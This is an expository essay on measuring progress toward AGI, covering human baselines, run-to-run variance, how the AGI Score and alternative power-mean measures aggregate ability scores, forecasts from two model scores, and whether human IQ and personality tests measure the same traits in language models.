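The AGI Score has no human sample of its own, and Hendrycks and colleagues take the human results they use from several groups. They compare an AI's performance on Raven's puzzles with that of "a human population", and its verbal fluency with that of a typical well-educated adult. The pass mark for deduction is 86%, the human accuracy on an existing logic benchmark. The top grade on an Advanced Placement exam often puts a student at about the 80th percentile or better, but only among those who took the exam, most of them teenagers who had just studied the subject. The "well-educated adult" in the definition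 therefore combines results from groups of people who never took the same battery.

As with IQ norms, the choice of group changes the result. Suppose 1,000 adults take a reasoning test and a model gets 41 of 60 questions right:

| Comparison group (invented numbers) | People | People the model beats | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 1,000 | 700 | 70% |
| Upper secondary education or more | 800 | 510 | 64% |
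| University degree | 300 | 120 | 40% |

A company could truthfully advertise the model as better than most adults, and a critic could truthfully reply that most graduates beat it.

A human baseline depends on the statistic used as well as the group tested. For ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, the leaderboard lists a human score of 100%. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* explains that this means at least two of the people who tried each puzzle, usually nine or ten, solved at least part of it. An average of about 4.8 people solved each of the 120 puzzles used to rank AI systems, so the average person scored roughly 53% or less. An AI that scored 60% would therefore be far behind "humans" on the leaderboard but ahead of the average participant. The Decoder reported that when ARC-AGI-3 came out, its human standard was the second-best of ten first-time players.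 ARC Prize now uses the upper median player, who needs more moves to finish a game and is therefore easier for an AI to match.

### What human studies leave out

Many AI papers give too little information for readers to judge their human scores, even if the studies behind them were careful. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 101 papers that introduced tests in which a model answers questions about images. Of these, 52 had no human results, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one stated a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution.

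Kang and colleagues then measured how much such details matter. They took 960 questions from ten benchmarks and reduced each to a choice between two answers. Participants saw some images for 80 milliseconds and others for as long as they liked, and they read the question either only after the image or before it as well. These are the results of the 100 people who took part online:

| How people saw the image | Correct answers |
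|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds, question afterwards | 66.9% |
| 80 milliseconds, question first | 68.7% |
| As long as they liked, question afterwards | 75.8% |
| As long as they liked, question first | 81.0% |

Of the 20 models tested, 13 beat the people in the top row and only six beat those in the bottom row. On one benchmark, the gap between viewing conditions reached 24 points.

Kang and colleagues recommend the conditions in the bottom row as the standard, since they are closest to how a model takes the test. But even these can put people at a disadvantage. On V\*, a benchmark about small details in large images, participants got 60.6% right, compared with a published human score of 98.95%. The comparison is rough, because the published figure covers the full benchmark with its original answer options. Kang and colleagues suspect that some details were too small to see on a fixed-size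 screen, and they advise letting people zoom in.

Human scores also depend on how much people want to do well. ARC Prize paid the participants in its ARC-AGI-2 study $5 for each puzzle they solved within 90 minutes. The forum post on that baseline points out that participants could earn the most by skipping the hard puzzles. A low human score could therefore partly reflect the pay scheme. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes the payments, the 90-minute sessions in San Francisco and the rule that everyone had a single attempt at each game, so readers can at least check for similar problems in the later test.

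Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI, developers should report most of what the image papers left out: how many people took part, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, how long they had, what resources they could use, and how the human test differed from the AI's. Developers with no human results have to explain why. None of these items is specific to chemistry or biology, so a cognitive battery could adopt the list unchanged.

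### One run is not enough

A person who retakes a test remembers some of it, but a model can retake it from a fresh start, and its score will often change. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran 500 programming tasks ten times for each of 12 combinations of model, harness and temperature (a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word). Depending on the combination, the best of the ten runs scored 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points higher than the worst.

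Model outputs still varied between runs with the temperature set to zero, which in theory should make them identical. Tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change a word near the start, and the text after it then changes too. The zero setting also lowered one model's average score from 31.4% to 20.4% in one of the harnesses, so an examiner who chose it for consistency would have measured a weaker system.

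An average score also doesn't show how dependable a system is. In another harness, the same model solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. Given five attempts at each task, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time. All three figures are accurate, but if the people in the comparison had one attempt at each task, the 34.4% is the figure to compare with their results.

Weaker models' scores can vary more between identical runs. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), a study of AI systems that diagnose the causes of faults, three identical runs with the model Luna gave 62%, 69% and 76%. With the stronger Sol, no setup's scores varied by more than 4.5 points. Scores on small tests can also vary between identical runs, so some apparent effects of the harness may be luck. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that a change of harness moved GPT-4o's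 score on 15 customer-service tasks from 0.667 to 0.400. But when the researchers repeated one test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 without changing anything, its score went from 0.733 to 0.867.

Pass marks make this worse. Suppose a model has an 84% chance of getting each of 100 questions right, and it earns a point only if it scores above 85%. It will earn the point in about one run out of three. A developer who runs the test three times and reports the best result will report a pass about 70% of the time.

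The quality of the prompt can also greatly affect what a test reveals, as Burnell and colleagues warn. Kang and colleagues averaged each model's results over up to five versions of the prompt. This is fairer than picking the best-performing version, which would give the model a form of coaching that the human participants don't get.

Burnell and colleagues want every score to come with an estimate of its uncertainty, covering the quality of the tasks, doubts about whether they measure the right ability, and random variation between runs. The human sample adds further uncertainty. If a system beats 50 people out of 100, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so its true position could be anywhere from the 40th to the 60th percentile. With 1,000 people, the margin falls to about 3 points. Percentiles near the top of the scale depend on very few people, since in a sample of 100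 the 98th and 99th percentiles differ by one person.

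## Turning the scores into a percentage of AGI

An examiner who has scored a model on ten abilities can publish the scores as a profile, as Burnell and colleagues propose. Hendrycks and colleagues also add the scores up. Each ability is worth ten points, so the total equals the arithmetic mean of the ten percentages. GPT-5 scored 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30, in the order of the AGI Score's list, for a mean of 57%.

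### What adding up assumes

When scores are summed, a point gained on one ability makes up for a point lost on any other. This property is called compensability. Suppose engineers made GPT-5 fast enough to score all ten points for speed instead of three, but ruined its on-the-spot reasoning in the process, so that it lost all seven of its points there. Its total would still be 57%.

Hendrycks and colleagues provide the total "for convenience" and say that it could mislead. They warn that a system that scored 90% overall but zero on long-term memory storage would have a form of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. They also compare a mind to an engine, whose power depends on its weakest parts. If that were literally true, the right summary of GPT-5 would be its lowest score, which is zero.

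How far a strength can make up for a weakness depends on the job. People with profound amnesia can often hold a conversation and solve puzzles, but they may be unable to live alone. Similarly, a model without lasting memory can answer a calculus question but will probably do badly on a three-month project. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* accepts a sum of scores as a description of test results, but not as the basis for a decision in which one kind of failure is unacceptable. For example, a legal assistant's skill with numbers doesn't make up for citing a case that nobody can find.

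### Choosing the weights

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weighting is "a strong claim that all abilities matter equally". A slow system can still learn and reason over time, but a system that retains nothing can't build on experience. Reynolds would weight each ability mainly by how closely it is tied to the general factor, *g*, in people, and partly by how much other abilities depend on that ability. One illustrative set gives 14% to reasoning, 13% each to knowledge and mathematics, 12% each to working memory and to reading and writing, 8% each to vision and hearing, 7% each to memory storage and retrieval, and 6% to speed.

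With these weights GPT-5 gets 64% instead of 57%, and GPT-4 gets 30% instead of 27%. But they worsen the problem Reynolds complained about, because storage now counts for less. A system with no lasting memory can reach 93% with these weights, compared with 90% on the AGI Score. Changing the weights changes how many points a system loses for a missing ability, but no ordinary set of weights can make that ability a requirement.

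Other choices change the total by more. If each weight can vary from 5% to 15%, GPT-5's total can range from 43.5% to 70.5%. The way abilities are divided also affects the weighting. Hendrycks and colleagues count memory storage and memory retrieval as two abilities, while the version of CHC theory that Reynolds uses treats them as one. If they were one of nine equally weighted abilities, GPT-5 would get 61%. Reynolds recommends publishing the total under both equal and unequal weights, so that readers can see how much it depends on the weighting.

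Even equal weights don't give the abilities equal influence on a ranking, as Reynolds points out in the later paper *When benchmark inferences do not compose*. Suppose all new models score between 95% and 100% on reading and writing but anywhere from 0% to 100% on hearing. Reading and writing can then separate two models' totals by at most half a percentage point, while hearing can separate them by up to ten.

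### Averages that penalise weak abilities

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, keeps the ten scores and their equal weights but replaces the arithmetic mean with a power mean:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here *s*ᵢ is the score on ability *i* and *n* is the number of abilities. The exponent *p* controls how much a strength can compensate for a weakness. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. The formula is undefined when *p* is 0, so Fourati uses the value it approaches as *p* nears 0, which is the geometric mean (the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores). When *p* is −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean, which is lower still if the scores are uneven. As *p* falls further, the result approaches the lowest score.

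A system with only two abilities, scored at 80% and 20%, has an arithmetic mean of 50%, a geometric mean of 40% and a harmonic mean of 32%. A system that scores 50% on both abilities gets 50% on all three means.

Fourati doesn't choose one value of *p*. The proposed measure is the average of the results for all values from −1 to 1, or half the area under the curve:

$$\text{AGI}_{\text{AUC}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} M_p \, dp$$

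These are Fourati's results:

| | Arithmetic mean (*p* = 1) | *p* = 0.5 | Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

(The 58% is one point higher than the total Hendrycks and colleagues give.) Measured by area, GPT-5 is still far ahead of GPT-4, but it scores about a quarter of the maximum instead of more than half.

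### What a zero does to the result

A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, and a harmonic mean would require dividing by zero. Fourati therefore replaces any score below a tiny minimum, or floor, with the floor itself, which is one in a million. This looks like a technicality, but GPT-5 has a zero for memory storage, and its result depends heavily on the floor. Recalculating from its published profile gives:

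| Value used for memory storage | Geometric mean | Area |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 15% | 23% |
| One in a thousand | 31% | 28% |
| One in a hundred | 39% | 36% |
| One in ten (if GPT-5 had earned one storage point) | 49% | 48% |

In the first three rows GPT-5 is exactly the same model. (Fourati's printed formula applies the floor to scores that run from 0 to 100, not from 0 to 1. Taken literally, it gives a geometric mean of about 10%.)

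The floor can even change which of two models ranks higher. A rival that scored 25% on every ability, and so had an area of 25%, would beat GPT-5 if the floor were one in a million but lose if it were one in a thousand. More testing would be unlikely to settle which floor to use. A model that gets none of 100 memory questions right could still have a true success rate as high as about 3%, and asking it a million questions is impractical.

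The last row shows the effect of a new version earning one point for storage. Its AGI Score would rise from 57% to 58%, while its area would more than double, from 23% to 48%. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% (three points) on storage, and takes its much larger area as a sign that modest improvements to the weakest abilities matter most. That may well be right, but about four-fifths of the increase in area comes from the first point, mainly because it removes the zero.

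Fourati also tries geometric means within each ability. GPT-5's reasoning score then drops from 70% to 19% because it failed the card-sorting test, which is worth one point in ten. Its hearing score drops from 60% to about 1%. Fourati concludes that even the 24% is probably too generous. The drops could equally be a reason to distrust the method, since anyone who divides an ability finely enough will eventually find a part on which the system, or a person, scores zero.

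As outside support, Fourati notes that GPT-5 Pro's 18% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles is closer to the 24% than to the 58%, and that GPT-4's score of roughly 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, is close to its 7%. This is weak evidence, because the same models would have scored higher on easier tests and the percentages would no longer have matched.

The method works better when no score is close to zero. Fourati applied it to Gemini 3 Pro's results on 17 benchmarks. The lowest result was 23.4%, so the floor had no effect. The arithmetic mean of the results is 72% and the area is 67%, so the penalty for unevenness is modest.

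### Requiring a pass in every ability

Another option is to require a system to reach a set standard on every ability instead of averaging its scores. Burnell and colleagues interpret their profiles roughly this way. In their view, a system below the human median on any of the ten faculties has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real tasks. A system above the median on all ten is likely to do well in many real situations, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the human sample.

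Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, applies a similar rule to the claim that AGI has already arrived because AI outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim may be right if doing better on many tasks is enough. The psychometric definition that Hendrycks and colleagues use also has a well-educated adult as its standard, but Aguilera Briones takes it to require parity across the whole profile, which GPT-5 lacks because of its memory. People can therefore agree on what a model can do and use the same phrase for the standard, but still disagree about whether the model is AGI. Aguilera Briones does not say which rule is correct, but argues that anyone who makes such a claim should state which one they are using.

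The threshold rule and the averages differ less than they appear to, because a system gets 100% on either the AGI Score or Fourati's measure only if it has full marks for all ten abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues could therefore agree with Fourati about which systems are AGI and disagree only about how to describe the rest. A high enough total also limits how far strong abilities can compensate for a weak one. A system with a total of 95% must have at least half marks for every ability, whereas a system with 90% can have a zero.

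A threshold rule has its own drawbacks. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both fail, so the result doesn't show the progress between them. Counting the abilities passed would show it. With a pass mark of 90%, GPT-4 passes none and GPT-5 passes three. Chance also matters more under a threshold rule. If a system good enough to qualify has a 95% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it will pass all ten only about 60% of the time. A system can also fail because of a single ability that few people would consider essential. If the rule required full marks, an AI with no sense of rhythm would fail even if it were excellent at everything else.

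### Why 57% is not a distance

*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), an essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers, describes GPT-5 as "roughly halfway to AGI". Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the essay, is also a co-author of the AGI Score. Points on the AGI Score are not equally hard to earn, so GPT-5's 57 points out of 100 don't show that it is about halfway there. A model gets one point for handling letters and words, which is tested with questions such as which letter is missing from "do_r". Long-term memory storage is worth ten points, and no model had this ability when the essay was written.

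Because the hallucination test has a 5% limit, a developer could cut a model's rate of false answers from 50% to 6%, making the model far more trustworthy, without changing its score. A further cut to 4% would add four points.

Equal gains in the score also don't take equal time. AI researchers took about 70 years to build a system that scored 27%, then 29 months to add another 30 points. The remaining 43 points could take less than 29 months or much longer.

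The 57% is GPT-5's share of the available points under one list of tasks and one set of weights. Fourati similarly warns, about the alternative measure, that a system with a serious weakness in an essential ability "cannot be described as achieving a given fraction of AGI".

### A forecast based on the gaps

Khoja and Hiscott make better use of the battery when they treat it as a list of problems engineers still have to solve. They sort the advances needed into three sizes: ordinary research and engineering, a breakthrough comparable to the first reasoning models of 2024, and a shift as large as the one that produced today's language models. They then go through the abilities on which GPT-5 lost points.

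| Gap | Evidence from 2025 | Advance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Visual reasoning | On part of a spatial reasoning test, GPT-4o scored 43.8%, GPT-5 70.8% and people 88.9% | Ordinary |
| Understanding how objects behave | The best models were only slightly better than chance at judging whether videos were physically plausible | Ordinary |
| Visual working memory | On a navigation test, GPT-4o scored 38.8% and GPT-5 59.7%, still below the human average | Ordinary |
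| Hearing and voice | A start-up's voice models were well ahead of those from the largest AI companies | Ordinary |
| Hallucinations | GPT-5 made up answers to more than 30% of factual questions, and Anthropic's Claude models did so far less often | Ordinary |
| Long-term memory storage | Models kept nothing after a session ended | A breakthrough |

They attribute most of the remaining trouble with reasoning to poor visual perception. The best models scored 15 to 40 points higher on Raven's puzzles when given a written description instead of the picture. An engineer also found that enlarging the ARC-AGI puzzles, without changing their logic, made models do much worse.

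Khoja estimates a 50% chance that a company will publicly release a model with an AGI Score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on a repost of Khoja and Hiscott's essay, he wrote that the newest models had made him more confident in these figures.

Some of the reasons are stronger than others. When one company has already solved most of a problem, as with voices and hallucinations, it is reasonable to expect others to catch up. The case for expecting progress in physical understanding is weaker, because models had hardly begun to improve on that test and Khoja and Hiscott rely on the general tendency of AI to get better at most things. No model can score above 90% without long-term storage, or above 95% without more than half of the storage points. The forecast therefore depends largely on when somebody makes a breakthrough in continual learning,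 the one gap that Khoja and Hiscott say ordinary engineering will not close.

The outcome could also depend on the grader. If by then a model kept detailed notes and consulted them smoothly, a grader who counted the notes as part of the model might announce that it had passed 95%, while one who followed Hendrycks and colleagues would not.

### What two scores can support

It is tempting to draw a line through GPT-4's 27% in March 2023 and GPT-5's 57% in August 2025 and see when it reaches 95%. The answer depends on the kind of line:

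| Assumption | Date of reaching 95% |
|---|---|
| The score grows by the same percentage each month | March 2027 |
| The score gains the same number of points each month | August 2028 |
| Growth follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve that flattens near 100% | August 2030 |
| Fourati's area gains the same number of points each month | August 2035 |

The first three curves pass exactly through the two AGI Scores, so we can't use the scores to choose between them. The second and third dates fall within the years Khoja names, but that doesn't support the forecast, because the curve that reaches 95% in March 2027 fits the scores equally well.

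Extrapolating each of the ten abilities separately gives another answer. If storage, retrieval and speed stay flat, as they did between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and the other seven abilities rise to full marks, the total stops at 77%, short of 95%. Much of GPT-5's gain also came from adding image and sound input, which developers can do only once.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, separates two questions about the distance to AGI: whether the current trajectory will continue, and whether it leads to the right destination. Two scores provide almost no evidence on the first question. The second depends on whether the ten abilities are the right ones, and more scores on the same list cannot establish that.

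The two scores support a firm ranking. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities and better on seven, so it scores at least as high under any set of weights and any of Fourati's averages. The profiles also show where progress had stalled. To estimate the speed of progress, somebody would have to score several more models with the same tasks and grader.

### The case for a single number

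Much of the argument about when AGI will arrive is between people who use the term differently. Khoja and Hiscott note that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. A month earlier, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had predicted that by the end of 2026 or 2027 AI would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across many disciplines. The two predictions may not conflict, because an AI could do what Clark described and still lack something Karpathy considers essential. If both had predicted when an AI would reach an AGI Score of 95%, people could at least see how far apart they were.

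A public definition also makes it harder to change the standard after seeing the results. Hendrycks and colleagues complain that the criteria for AGI shift whenever AI masters something new. They cite a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Outsiders would have trouble checking that, and a company could meet the standard with a product that was not generally intelligent. By contrast, anyone with access to a model can try the tasks behind the AGI Score and dispute a particular point. Critics can also recalculate the total, because Hendrycks and colleagues published the ten scores and their weights. If they had published only GPT-5's total of 57%, nobody could have worked out how much its missing memory affected it.

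These advantages last only as long as the rules stay fixed. Aguilera Briones gives the psychometric definition top marks for being testable and for naming its comparison group, but only a middling mark for stability, because people can still choose the weights, how to adapt human tests and how to combine the scores. A group that wants to publish a total could avoid much of this instability by fixing the tasks and weights before testing, numbering each version, and rescoring old models whenever the rules change.

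Laws and contracts that depend on whether a system is AGI need a yes-or-no answer. An average score is a poor basis for that answer, because a system that is slightly weak at everything and a system that forgets every conversation can both score 90%. A list of required abilities, each with its own pass mark, would be safer.

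## Whether a human test measures the same ability in a machine

Every way of combining the scores relies on tests that psychologists have checked only on people. A small program from 2003 showed that an ordinary human score can mean little when a machine gets it.

*A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes a program of about 960 lines that identified the type of question from keywords such as "number" and "sequence", then tried a few standard rules to find the answer. It averaged 96 across 12 IQ tests, close to the human average of 100. It scored between 95 and 112.5 on nine of the tests, and 59, 60 and 84 on the other three. Sanghi and Dowe say it struggled with tests of language and general knowledge.

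Sanghi and Dowe helped the program by retyping most of the questions into a format it could read. When it couldn't process a question at all, such as a picture puzzle with five options, they gave it a fifth of a point, the average score from guessing. They hadn't yet written code for several common types of question, including number matrices and "odd one out". But even a perfect version would have been the kind of machine that Legg and Hutter later warned about, one that could get a respectable IQ score but do nothing else useful.

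In 2011 the psychologist Douglas Detterman challenged computer scientists to build a machine that could take a new set of intelligence tests that he and his colleagues would write. He doubted that anyone would try soon. Dowe and Hernandez-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, replied that the 2003 program had already done quite well on standard tests. It would probably have failed Detterman's new tests, though, because it failed whenever a question departed from the usual forms.

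### Why a test belongs to a population

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) argues that a language model's score on a human test may give no information about the trait the test measures in humans. The paper compares this to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, where a reading of zero would not mean that the robot is dead.

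Sühr and colleagues base their argument on how psychologists make a test. Psychologists start with a theory of the trait and write items that should reflect it. They give the items to a sample of people, discard items that don't fit the theory, and check whether the scores predict anything. All the evidence that the test works therefore comes from one population, such as English-speaking adults, and supports conclusions about members of that population. Nobody would use the SAT, an American university entrance exam, to assess young children. Sühr and colleagues think that a language model is further from the original population than a child is from a teenager, and that researchers would therefore have to repeat the process for models before interpreting their scores.

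A human test might not measure the same ability in a machine, either because the trait affects the machine's answers differently or because the machine doesn't have the trait at all. Olawale Salaudeen, who co-wrote the paper, also worked on the AGI Score.

### Measurement invariance

Psychologists have a name for the condition that would make the scores comparable. A test has measurement invariance if it relates to the underlying ability in the same way in both groups. In a simple model,

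$$\text{score} = \alpha + \lambda \times \text{ability} + \text{error}$$

where the intercept α is the expected score at an ability of zero (the human average, say), and the loading λ is the number of points that each extra unit of ability adds. Suppose a person and two AI models all score 30 on a vocabulary test. Ignoring error, their abilities could be quite different:

| Test-taker (invented numbers) | Intercept | Loading | Score | Ability |
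|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 20 | 10 | 30 | 1.0 |
| Model A, whose score depends less on ability | 20 | 4 | 30 | 2.5 |
| Model B, which has also memorised some answers | 28 | 4 | 30 | 0.5 |

An examiner who used the human formula for all three would underrate Model A and overrate Model B. The examiner would also underestimate improvements in both models, because a four-point gain means 0.4 units of ability in the person and a full unit in either model.

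The formal definition, which Sühr and colleagues take from a 1993 paper by the statistician William Meredith, covers the whole distribution of scores:

$$F(X \mid \xi = y, g) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$$

Here *X* is the score, ξ is the ability and *g* is the group. Among test-takers with the same ability *y*, scores must have the same distribution in every group. Weaker versions include metric invariance, which requires only equal loadings, and scalar invariance, which also requires equal intercepts. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) treats the scalar version, or its equivalent for multiple-choice ratings, as the minimum for comparing two groups' average levels of a trait.

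Burnell and colleagues want to report percentiles such as "better than 80% of people at reasoning". If a reader takes that as a statement about reasoning ability, the comparison requires measurement invariance between people and the machine. If it means only that the machine answered more questions correctly than 80% of people did, it doesn't compare an underlying ability, so invariance doesn't matter.

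### Personality questionnaires

Much of the direct evidence on invariance comes from personality tests. Sühr and colleagues looked at the statement "I am someone who is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which is supposed to measure open-mindedness. Respondents rate their agreement with it on a five-point scale. In a sample of 470 people, the statement's standardised loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so open-mindedness accounted for 0.60², or 36%, of the variance in their answers. When GPT-4 answered the questionnaire 100 times, the loading was 0.25, or about 6% of the variance.

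This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the human loading describes differences between 470 individuals, while the 100 runs came from one model whose answers varied only by chance. It is a bit like asking one person the same questions 100 times and finding no pattern in the small variations. GPT-4 also gave the same answer every time to 18 of the 60 statements, so the researchers had to leave those out of the analysis. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population is open to dispute, and say nobody has settled what a representative sample of language models would be.

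In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 models questionnaires and behavioural tasks about personality and willingness to take risks. Between 81% and 90% of the variation between models came from a tendency to pick one end of the scale, or one labelled option, whatever the question was about. In people, the same bias accounted for 9% to 16% of the variation.

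Such a bias can easily make a model look human. Questionnaires usually include pairs of opposite statements, such as being talkative and being quiet, and reverse the scoring for one of them. A model that answers 4 out of 5 to everything therefore gets 4 on half the items and 2 on the rest, for an average of 3. That is within the range of human averages on one common questionnaire, which run from 2.89 to 3.66.

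The usual quality checks don't reliably catch when a human test measures something different in a machine. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites an earlier study of three models, which found that their answers could look consistent by the standard measure even when the five personality factors had disappeared from the data. It also cites evidence that models drift up to 1.2 standard deviations towards socially desirable answers as a questionnaire goes on, and that more capable models drift more.

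It is less clear how much of this applies to cognitive tests. A vocabulary question has a right answer, so a model that always picks the same option out of five will score only about 20%. Bias towards one option can't explain a very high score, but memorised answers could, and an awkward format could explain a very low one.

### Language models on the Wechsler scale

Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues (2024), in *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*, gave parts of the WAIS to ten language models. Two clinical psychologists marked the answers and converted them to the norms for people in their late twenties. Six of the models could take the picture tests, with these results on the IQ scale:

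| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 | 150 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 150 | 58 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 114 | 139 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 141 | 145 | 50 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 138 | 150 | 52 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 145 | 81 |

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues couldn't calculate a full IQ for any model, because that requires tests of processing speed and they saw no way to give those while keeping to the standard procedure. They also had to turn spoken instructions into text, so in tests such as digit span the models still had the material in front of them, which the researchers acknowledge is an advantage. The conversion also worked against some models. The researchers left in the word "Listen", and some models lost marks for reasons that had little to do with memory, because they replied that they couldn't hear or said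 "Okay, I'm listening!" instead of repeating the digits.

Scores could also differ widely within a single area. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored at the 9th percentile for defining words but above the 99.9th for general knowledge and for questions about social situations. The test's designers grouped these subtests together because people who do well on one tend to do well on the others.

These results are now history. The later paper *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* describes a new battery, the AIQ Benchmark, with harder items. Its designers included an unusually informative pair of tests. Both use puzzles about balancing scales, built on the same kind of equations, but one describes the scales in words and the other shows them in pictures. If the tests measured only mathematical reasoning, a model should do about equally well on both. These are the percentages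 of correct answers, along with the results of two other visual tests:

| Test | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing scales, in words | 61.5 | 89.7 | 97.4 |
| Balancing scales, in pictures | 28.2 | 69.2 | 97.4 |
| Completing a visual pattern | 35.6 | 62.2 | 80.0 |
| Finding what is missing from a picture | 55.1 | 63.3 | 79.6 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro solved more than twice as many problems presented in words as in pictures, so its low score on the picture version mostly reflected trouble with the pictures. By Gemini 3.1 Pro, the gap had disappeared. The rise in the picture score from 28.2% to 97.4% therefore reflects both better vision and better reasoning, and someone who saw only that score would overestimate how much the reasoning had improved. The test measured somewhat different things in different generations of one company's models, so invariance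 failed even between models.

The paper attributes slow progress on finding missing details to "a fundamental architectural bottleneck", but its figures don't support much confidence in that explanation. The test has only 49 pictures, the latest score could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 90%, and the score rose by 16 points between Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro. The new battery also has no human norms, so nobody can convert the newer scores into IQs and compare them with the 2024 IQs, which were in the 50s.

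Some of its tests may not measure the ability they are named for. In one "working memory" test, the model sees a string of up to 1,600 numbers and picks the identical string from four options. Gemini 3.1 Pro got every item right. A person with the page in front of them could do the same by slowly checking each digit, without remembering more than a few at a time.

### The argument in *Nature*

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (February 2026), Chen, Belkin and two colleagues, who work in philosophy, computer science and linguistics, argue that current AI already has general intelligence. They start from the way people judge one another. We decide that a colleague understands something by listening to what she says and watching her solve problems, without looking inside her head. The evidence builds up, and no single test is decisive. Chen and colleagues think that demanding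 more of a machine is a bias in favour of humans.

Chen and colleagues use three levels of evidence, according to Erika Johnson's summary for the University of California. The first level is adequate conversation and basic literacy. The second is gold-medal results in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields and competent practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discoveries, but few people make those, so general intelligence can't require them. Chen and colleagues judged that the best language models had reached the first two levels.

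They also reject requirements that we wouldn't apply to a person. Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. They answer the objection that models need far more examples than children do by arguing that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who reached the same level in a year.

This argument is less exposed to the problem of invariance than an IQ score is. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. If a machine can really do them, there is no need to infer a hidden trait from its scores. The definition also excludes the 2003 program, which could do only one kind of task.

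Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that success on benchmarks doesn't entail general intelligence. Two systems can give the same answers for different reasons, and the difference may show only when conditions change. The paper cites a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons could do this with photographs they had never seen, but nobody concluded that they could reason flexibly about people.

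In medical tests, some models kept giving correct answers after researchers removed information that the answers were supposed to depend on, but gave wrong answers after small changes to the questions. People and models often gave news sources the same reliability ratings. But when a source was controversial and the evidence was mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident ratings.

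These are good reasons to doubt that a high score will carry over to real use, but they don't justify the stronger claim by Quattrociocchi and colleagues that similar behaviour gives "no insight" into the processes behind it. Researchers found the differences over news sources and medical questions by observing behaviour under more varied conditions, which is the kind of evidence Chen and colleagues recommend. The examples therefore count against Chen and colleagues' conclusion more than against their method.

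The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* that a large enough table listing an answer for every possible question could pass any typed test, and nobody would call it intelligent. When a person answers well, we know that a human brain produced the answer, and Maudlin thinks this is legitimate evidence. He compares it with judging fruit in a shop, where a glance is normally enough, but not if you know that people have been filling the shelves with convincing fakes.

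A table like that would be larger than the visible universe, so it isn't a realistic explanation of how any AI passes a test. Maudlin accepts this and says that it doesn't affect the principle. But in practice an examiner needs to consider only the plausible explanations of a high score, and can rule out memorised answers by using questions that nobody has published. If a system then did well on many kinds of unfamiliar tasks, the two sides would have little left to disagree about except what to call it.

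### Human tests as predictors

Human tests can be worth giving to a machine even if they measure something different in it. In *Measuring an Artificial Intelligence System's Performance on a Verbal IQ Test*, Ohlsson, Sloan and colleagues (2015) gave a preschool test to ConceptNet 4, an AI system for common-sense knowledge. The system did best on vocabulary and on saying how two things are alike, and worst on word reasoning and on comprehension questions such as why people shake hands. The researchers say this doesn't mean the system has the verbal abilities of a four-year-old, but they defend the test as an objective way to compare systems and find out what needs work.

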